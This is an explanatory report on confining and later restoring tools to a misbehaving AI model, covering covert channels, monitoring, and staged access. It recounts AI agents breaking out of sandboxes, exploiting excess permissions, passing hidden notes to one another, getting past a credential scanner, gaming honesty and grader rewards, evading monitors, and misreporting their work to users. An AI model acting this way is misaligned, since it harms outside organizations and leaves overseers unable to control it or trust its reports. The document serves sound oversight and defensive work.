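The argument applies whenever readers can't tell a good answer from a bad one, as happens when people consult a model because it knows more than they do. It can therefore apply to today's flagged models, even though they are not superintelligent and their overseers can check much of what they write.

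Some of Lampson's rules help here, such as the rule that a confined program must be memoryless, keeping nothing from one use to the next. Applying this rule to a flagged model means starting a fresh conversation for each question, so that the model can't build up a relationship with a reader or carry out a plan across several answers. This also makes the model less useful for long projects.

If a confined program calls an untrusted program, the developer must confine the second program too. A developer might describe a model as text-only because it has no tools, while sending its answers to an agent that has a shell. If that agent follows any instructions it reads, the model effectively has a shell as well. The developer should not count a flagged model as text-only unless its answers go only to people or to software that can't act on them.

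Lampson also recommended restricting the form of legitimate outputs. His example was the bill sent to a program's owner, which could hide a message unless its format was fixed. Similarly, if a model must answer by choosing one of four options, each answer carries at most two bits of information. The model can still choose the wrong option, but it can't add an argument, a false explanation or a request. This works for tasks such as sorting bug reports by type, but not for explaining a bug.

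Programs can also exchange information through channels that nobody built for communication, which Lampson called covert channels. For example, one program might vary how heavily it uses a shared machine while another measures how fast the machine runs. OpenAI's red team found a real covert channel when its agents passed messages through shared hardware.

According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply to Lampson that developers could close the other kinds of channel with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to slow the system unreasonably. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. This works well for a large database but badly for a password, because a short secret can leak quickly even at a low rate. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key would take a little over four minutes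 to send.

A dedicated computer avoids much of this trouble, because no other program is there to measure the load.

### How a missing tool can provoke a workaround

If a flagged model loses a tool but still has tasks that need it, it may look for a substitute. One of Anthropic's models broke into a real company's application after failing to reach its intended target, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

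After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI examined the written reasoning of the models involved and found that they had increasingly learned during training to probe and exploit their surroundings, especially when the expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and set its update time to a given value, but the site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had far more permissions than it needed, and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. It then received a reward for completing the task.

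Another agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the setup to access and copy the original, and also received a reward. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but at its scale it has trouble ensuring that a model can solve every task in the intended way.

A developer that disables a collaboration tool can't assume that its agents will stop collaborating. OpenAI trains some models to work together through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without that tool left notes in shared infrastructure, sometimes only as reminders to themselves. Other agents found the notes, inferred that other agents were present and started collaborating there. In one training run that OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited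 data, rose sharply.

Anthropic tested the connection with training more directly by deliberately training a large model on 80 real training environments in which models could cheat. It then put the model in simulated scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, including those of other organizations. It also repeatedly tried to get around monitoring so it could cheat. To satisfy a grader, it would give advice on building biological weapons, a harm that text alone can do.

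After this training, the model misbehaved more in the hacking simulations than it had before, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. The comparison is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause severe misconduct. It doesn't show how much of this summer's misconduct had that cause, because Anthropic deliberately picked flawed environments and another language model simulated the results of every tool call. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause.

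The problem also occurred outside the experiment. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in the spring, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems that included cheating, broken tasks and faulty settings. The Tribune reports that Anthropic is repairing such environments and extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use. These changes may help future models, but not a model flagged today, which has already been trained.

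Despite these risks, leaving the tools in place is no safer, because a model with an open connection can do harm without a workaround. But a developer that removes a tool and still assigns the task that required it recreates the conditions in which earlier models were rewarded for breaking rules.

### Withdrawing the tasks and letting the model stop

The developer has to find the tasks that need a missing tool before it can withdraw them. Some are obvious because their instructions mention a web page or a database. Others need a tool only at one step, as OpenAI's spreadsheet task did. Anthropic asks its testing partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle before they start. A developer can run a similar check by having a person or an unflagged model attempt a sample of the tasks under the new restrictions. It should also turn off any software that automatically resubmits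 failed tasks, or the model may be given the same impossible task hundreds of times.

Some impossible tasks will still reach the model, so it needs an accepted way to report that it can't proceed. The software could offer a simple function that ends the run, records the task and sends it to a person. The instructions and any scoring should not treat the report as a failure. If a run can only end with an answer, the model has to invent one or find a workaround.

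The report should use a short list of reasons, such as "missing tool", "missing file" or "unclear instruction", because the model could use a free-form report to argue for getting its tools back. If a reviewer needs more detail, the software can supply the last few actions from the log.

The wording of the restriction also matters. Anthropic advises its partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). That claim was false in the July incidents, which may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real. The developer can tell a flagged model not to use a tool and to report any task that requires it. The developer doesn't have to explain its suspicions to the model.

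A model may abuse the option to stop by declining work it can do, either to avoid effort or to hide an ability. The developer can measure this by mixing in tasks it knows the model can complete with its remaining tools. If the model reports many of those tasks as impossible, its other reports are less reliable.

Rewarding the reports in further training could make matters worse. While training Claude Mythos Preview in February, Anthropic noticed that the model was gaming a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers and caveats. It was also writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments. A reward for admitting that a task is impossible could similarly teach a model to say so whenever that earns the reward.

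If training penalizes a model each time a monitor catches it trying to escape, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of learning not to escape. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses during training to reduce this risk. A developer that doesn't yet understand why its model misbehaved would do better to stop training it while the restrictions are in force.

### The cost in lost usefulness

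The most obvious drawback of removing tools is that the model completes fewer tasks, though how many fewer depends on the work. A model that summarizes documents may work almost as well without a shell, while one that fixes software can no longer test its repairs.

Published test scores are a poor guide to how much useful work is lost when a model's tools are removed, because the tests rarely match both the developer's work and its exact restrictions. The developer can measure the loss better by rerunning old tasks with and without the tools, if it records both how many tasks succeed and how long people spend checking the results.

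Take an invented example. With its tools, a coding agent produces 80 good fixes from 100 tasks, and a person spends 10 minutes reviewing each attempt. Without them, it produces 50 good fixes, and each review takes 30 minutes because the reviewer has to run the tests:

With tools: 100 × 10 / 80 = 12.5 minutes per good fix

Without tools: 100 × 30 / 50 = 60 minutes per good fix

The success rate falls by less than half, but the time reviewers spend rises almost fivefold. Restrictions shift work from the model to people, which comparing scores alone would not show.

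Even a mild restriction can make a model less useful. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length and speed of an AI's replies, participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. The long, fast replies had also made the AI more persuasive. A developer that shortens a flagged model's answers should expect staff to complain that the model has become less helpful, and they may be right.

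### Monitoring and staff time

OpenAI's monitoring works in stages and uses roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it covers. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small piece of text. They pass possible problems on to automated investigators, which use much more computing to examine the model's actions and reasoning. Sending everything to the investigators would presumably use far more computing overall.

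The 20% compute figure depends on where OpenAI uses its monitoring system. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the system covers all training and evaluation with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, and that a spokesperson said the figure reflects internal research. The figure is therefore not an estimate for a customer product or a single flagged model.

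Monitoring a flagged model may use a lot of computing relative to the model itself but still little in total. Suppose a developer cuts the model's work to 1% of its former volume and uses as much computing for monitoring as for the model. Monitoring then uses 1% of the computing the model used before, compared with 20% at full volume under the ordinary system. Saving computing is therefore unlikely to be a good reason to monitor such a model less closely.

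Staff time is harder to reduce. In a hardening effort that began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. This gives some idea of how much engineering a company may need to tighten permissions that have accumulated over years, but the effort covered the whole company and mostly came before the July incidents, so it doesn't show how much work it takes to restrict one model.

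### Pressure to relax the limits

People whose work suffers under the restrictions will ask for exceptions. Each request will often be reasonable on its own, since most runs of a flagged model are harmless and the delay is real. Staff can see a missed deadline more easily than the harm a restriction prevented. After a few weeks without incidents, they may conclude that the restriction was unnecessary, when it could equally have prevented them.

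In a related failure in Anthropic's training program, automated monitors flagged faulty environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company was producing environments faster than it could check them. A long queue can lead reviewers to dismiss valid flags, as can pressure from the environments' owners, though Anthropic hasn't blamed such pressure. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and a developer could likewise require a written reason for every exception to a tool restriction.

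Users can also loosen a restriction without asking, even if they mean no harm. If a model no longer has a terminal, an engineer may paste its command into her own. This gives the model slightly delayed access to a shell with her permissions. She may also copy in a confidential file that the model can't open, or switch to another internal service that still runs the model with all its tools. Anthropic is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which suggests it considers honest mistakes a real risk.

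A developer can block the other service, but it can't easily stop people from copying text. It can tell everyone who uses the model what the model did, so they understand why its commands need checking before anyone runs them. It can also approve safe file requests quickly. People will paste a file in themselves if approval takes three days, but most probably won't bother if it takes ten minutes. For work that does need the missing tools, the developer should offer staff a different model from the start, so they don't improvise with the flagged one.

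## Deciding when to give tools back

A developer can refuse requests for exceptions for a while, but it eventually has to decide whether to give the flagged model any of its tools back. That decision depends on what the model would do with more access, which the developer has to find out while the model's access is still restricted.

### How OpenAI restored its long-running model

OpenAI described one such decision on July 20, 2026. It had built a model that could work alone for very long periods and had given employees limited, monitored access to it. The model then misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught.

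In one evaluation, the model competed in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's rules asked for entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After an hour of trying, the model found a flaw in the sandbox meant to block outside access, and it submitted its entry. Although the leak did little harm, nobody could undo it. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing.

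In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it contained a credential, so the model changed its approach to get past the scanner and told the user it was doing so. Each step could look acceptable if checked on its own.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. Its models had become worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this one to remember them better. It also gave users better ways to inspect what the model had done, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. A user who thinks the alert is false can let the model continue. With a flagged model, someone else should make that choice, because a user who is waiting for the result has a reason to dismiss the alert.

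To test the new monitoring, OpenAI put the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. The missed actions included the attempt to enter other employees' machines and a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end if it had not timed out. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

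### What the replay supports

The replay is reasonable evidence that the new safeguards catch more misconduct of the kinds OpenAI had already seen. The model still misbehaved during the test, so the replay doesn't show that its bad disposition had gone. OpenAI was relying largely on its ability to catch the model misbehaving.

OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed, and a small number would leave the monitor's miss rate uncertain. If a replay produced 20 serious violations and the monitor caught all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

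A replayed model may also act differently than it did the first time, which OpenAI attributes to randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the original situation. One clean replay may therefore mean only that the model happened to choose another action. A developer can reduce this problem by running each situation many times, with and without the new safeguards.

OpenAI found that improving a model's results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behavior in actual use, so such tests are worth having. But the situations here all came from failures that somebody had noticed, so they can't include a kind of misconduct that nobody has discovered. A developer could at least keep some incidents away from the people building the monitor and use them only for the final test.

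OpenAI claims that its newer monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face agents early. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company ran the system on the recorded activity, and it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape. This test is easy to repeat because the monitor receives exactly the same actions every time. But the model makes no choices during the replay, so the test can't show how a model would behave now, or whether it would act differently to avoid the new monitor.

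OpenAI also judged its own work. It chose the situations for the first replay, built the safeguards, rated the severity of what they missed and decided that the result was good enough. Another reviewer might have rated an attempt to enter colleagues' machines as more severe. That alone would have changed the result, because OpenAI could no longer have said that every miss was minor.

### Why good behavior in a sandbox is weak evidence

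A model with no network connection can't misuse one, so its good behavior offline is weak evidence of how it would behave online. The developer can give it a dummy tool, such as an email program that delivers nothing, and see how the model uses it. But the model may recognize that the tool is fake and behave well only because it suspects a test.

Researchers usually measure such awareness by counting the runs in which the model writes that it might be in a test. In the simulated laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. The count may also be too low, since a model can recognize a test without saying so.

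Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test or realize that a situation is real. Gemini interfered with the training job in 19 of those 20 runs, which must include at least 11 of the runs where it suspected a test. Among the Claude models that broke into real companies' systems, one stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but Opus 4.7 reached the same conclusion and continued. A developer therefore has to measure how a model behaves when it suspects a test, as well as how often it suspects one.

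Before returning tools, developers can give the model the same task in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and compare how often it misbehaves in each. Copies of real past jobs work well for the ordinary version. OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex, in a simulation for GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authority. A set that large can reveal much rarer misconduct than a small one, but even copies of real jobs may contain signs that they are copies.

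In guidelines published in September for reinforcement learning runs, OpenAI asks developers to track test awareness and set thresholds that block further work. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives no figures for the thresholds or for the awareness OpenAI has measured. OpenAI also says that automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This helps preserve the measurement of test awareness, because a model might learn to stop writing that it suspects a test if it lost points for doing so.

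The measurement may still become less reliable. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, acknowledges that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

### What a clean series of runs can show

Suppose a model breaks the rules in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no violations in n runs is:

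(1 − p)ⁿ

For small p this is close to e^(−np). The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean series would have only a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

After n runs without a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 3/n, so 3,000 clean runs give a limit of one in 1,000. At that rate, the developer could see 100 violations in the next 100,000 runs. If one of the 3,000 runs contains a violation, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or one in 630.

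The developer can use the same formula to decide how many runs to allow next. After n clean tests, it can allow n/3 real runs and expect no more than one violation, even if the true rate is at the upper limit. For example, 3,000 clean tests would justify 1,000 real runs. If one violation would be serious, the developer should allow far fewer runs.

All of this assumes that the model behaves in real use as it does in the tests. A model that adapts to being tested breaks that assumption. Suppose it always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and never mistakes real work for one. The tests it recognizes then provide no evidence about real use, and only the others count:

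| Share of 3,000 tests the model recognizes | Tests that count | 95% upper limit on violations | Violations possible in 100,000 real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 60% | 1,200 | 1 in 400 | 250 |
| 90% | 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 30 | 1 in 10 | 10,000 |

The developer usually doesn't know which row applies. If the model recognizes every test, running more of them doesn't help.

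Even if the model behaves honestly in the tests, the runs may not be independent. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, and the model's behavior depends mainly on the task, they may provide little more evidence than 30 runs. The tests also have to last long enough. OpenAI's long-running model needed an hour to find the flaw in its sandbox, so a thousand 30-minute runs of the same task might all have passed without incident.

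### A procedure for restoring access

Before restoring any tools, the developer should have evidence for its explanation of why the model misbehaved, and should specify exactly which version of the model the decision covers. It can then return tools in roughly the reverse of the order it removed them, skipping any that no current job needs. The steps below are a proposal for a model whose misconduct involved seeking access. If the model committed sabotage, write access should come back later than in these steps.

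| Step | What the model gets back | Evidence needed first | What cancels the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code execution in a disposable virtual machine with no network | Repeated replays of the original incident, including situations kept from the monitor's builders | An attempt to leave the machine or contact another run |
| 2 | Writing to a staging area | Clean trial changes, checked by reviewers who have also found flaws that the developer planted to test them | A harmful change, or a false report about the work |
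| 3 | Saved web pages and one internal service through a broker | Clean trials with a dummy service, and a thorough search for flaws in the real one | A request for data outside the job |
| 4 | Live, read-only access to one outside service | Clean use of the saved copy, and a successful drill of the alarm and automatic stop | An attempt to change anything or reach another service |
| 5 | Sending, spending or deleting, with a person approving each action | A long clean record at step 4 and an outside review | An attempt to act without approval |

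Each step needs its own evidence, because a thousand clean runs without network access don't show what the model would do with it. At each step, the developer should start with a dummy version of the tool where possible, then allow a limited number of real runs, and allow more if those are clean. For some models, the developer should stop permanently at step 2 or 3. For example, a coding agent may never need to send an email.

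OpenAI also started small in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess its models' behavior and validate its safeguards while its largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on August 28, after new safety and security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. Size is therefore not the only thing to consider, since a small experiment with an unfamiliar setup may be riskier than a large run that staff understand well.

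The developer should write down the conditions for removing a tool again before giving it back to the model, while nobody yet depends on it. A blocked attempt to misbehave should count, because it is evidence about the model's disposition even though the sandbox worked. The blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* makes a similar point in criticizing OpenAI's September guidelines, arguing that any intent or attempt to misbehave should count as an incident, even if the model abandons it for strategic reasons.

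Software should sandbox every copy of the model and remove its tools, and a person should decide afterwards whether the alarm was false. OpenAI's September escape shows what can happen otherwise. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company's explanation that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which left staff confused about whether it should have stopped.

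Restored access should also lapse when the developer retrains the model, changes the monitor or connects the tool to something new, because the earlier tests covered a different setup. Somebody then has to decide which of those tests still apply.

The developer has to search its own records for misconduct before each new step, because a lack of complaints from outsiders doesn't mean there was none. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations since July about unauthorized activity by its agents. Some of them may not have known until then.

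The job's owner should request the tool and explain why the job needs it, but someone else should decide, and that person should be responsible for safety and lose nothing if the work stays on hold. A security engineer who has tested the sandbox's boundary should be able to veto an approval. Access to outside systems also calls for a reviewer from outside the company, because people outside it would bear much of the harm from a mistake.

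OpenAI's guidelines require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and allow for written dissents. thezvi would also require approval from the board and members of the technical staff, so that the decision isn't left to a single level of management. OpenAI wrote in November that its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether its protections are adequate, and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, but this wording doesn't specify which decisions reach either group.

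Before returning tools to a flagged model, a developer would want to know whether training gave the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions, whether demanding tests bring out such behavior, whether the model has attempted it during internal use, and whether its reasoning would reveal it. Apollo Research will investigate these questions at OpenAI, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo is one of four outside organizations that signed agreements with OpenAI on November 16 to examine its safety work from inside, and its review is limited to six people over four months.

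OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction solely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can say how a redaction affects its conclusions. But it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argues in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is too narrow. Only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees, she says, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. This matters when deciding whether to restore a model's tools, because an engineer may mention doubts about a monitor in conversation long before they appear in a report. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that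 it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

### Three decisions to compare

A safety case can bring together the evidence for each step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats it as an argument about deployment in a given context. For a flagged model, that context would include the model version, the tool, the job and the number of runs. A safety case for running code offline would not cover the same model with a web browser.

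OpenAI's September statement has much of what a restoration procedure needs. In it, OpenAI asks for tests of alignment, containment and monitoring, named approvers, a way to pause or roll back a run, an investigation after each incident, and records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter. But as The Indian Express points out, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not a model's later use inside or outside the company, so they would not have applied to the decision to restore the long-running model's internal access. They also don't set an order for returning tools.

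Anthropic's condition for ending its internet cutoff is simpler. The Tribune reports that the restriction will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. This rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restore access. But the condition, as reported, has no numerical threshold, deadline or outside judge, so careful people could disagree about whether Anthropic had met it.

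OpenAI's restart on October 1 was only a partial restoration, since training resumed offline. As of November 18, OpenAI was still keeping training offline and having teams of its strongest models attack the boundary. Later that month, OpenAI proposed that developers across the industry be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass successive capability thresholds. It wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the models. The proposal is about building more capable models rather than returning tools, but a developer could apply the same test to a flagged model and keep its tools off while monitors can't reliably follow what the model is doing.

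OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal*, which thezvi quotes, that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead without asking permission, and that it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and reported that it was better aligned than its predecessor, so the good results for that version did not carry over to the next.

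OpenAI could presumably have released GPT-6.1 Astra with fewer tools. That might have dealt with the unsafe use of outside services, but not with false reports to users, which a model can write without tools. The company instead hopes to train future versions from the same base model (the network before later training). It already had GPT-6 Astra to offer customers, which must have made the decision easier. Similarly, a developer with another model that can do the work doesn't have to find a safe way to give the flagged model its tools back, and can keep it only for research into why it misbehaved.
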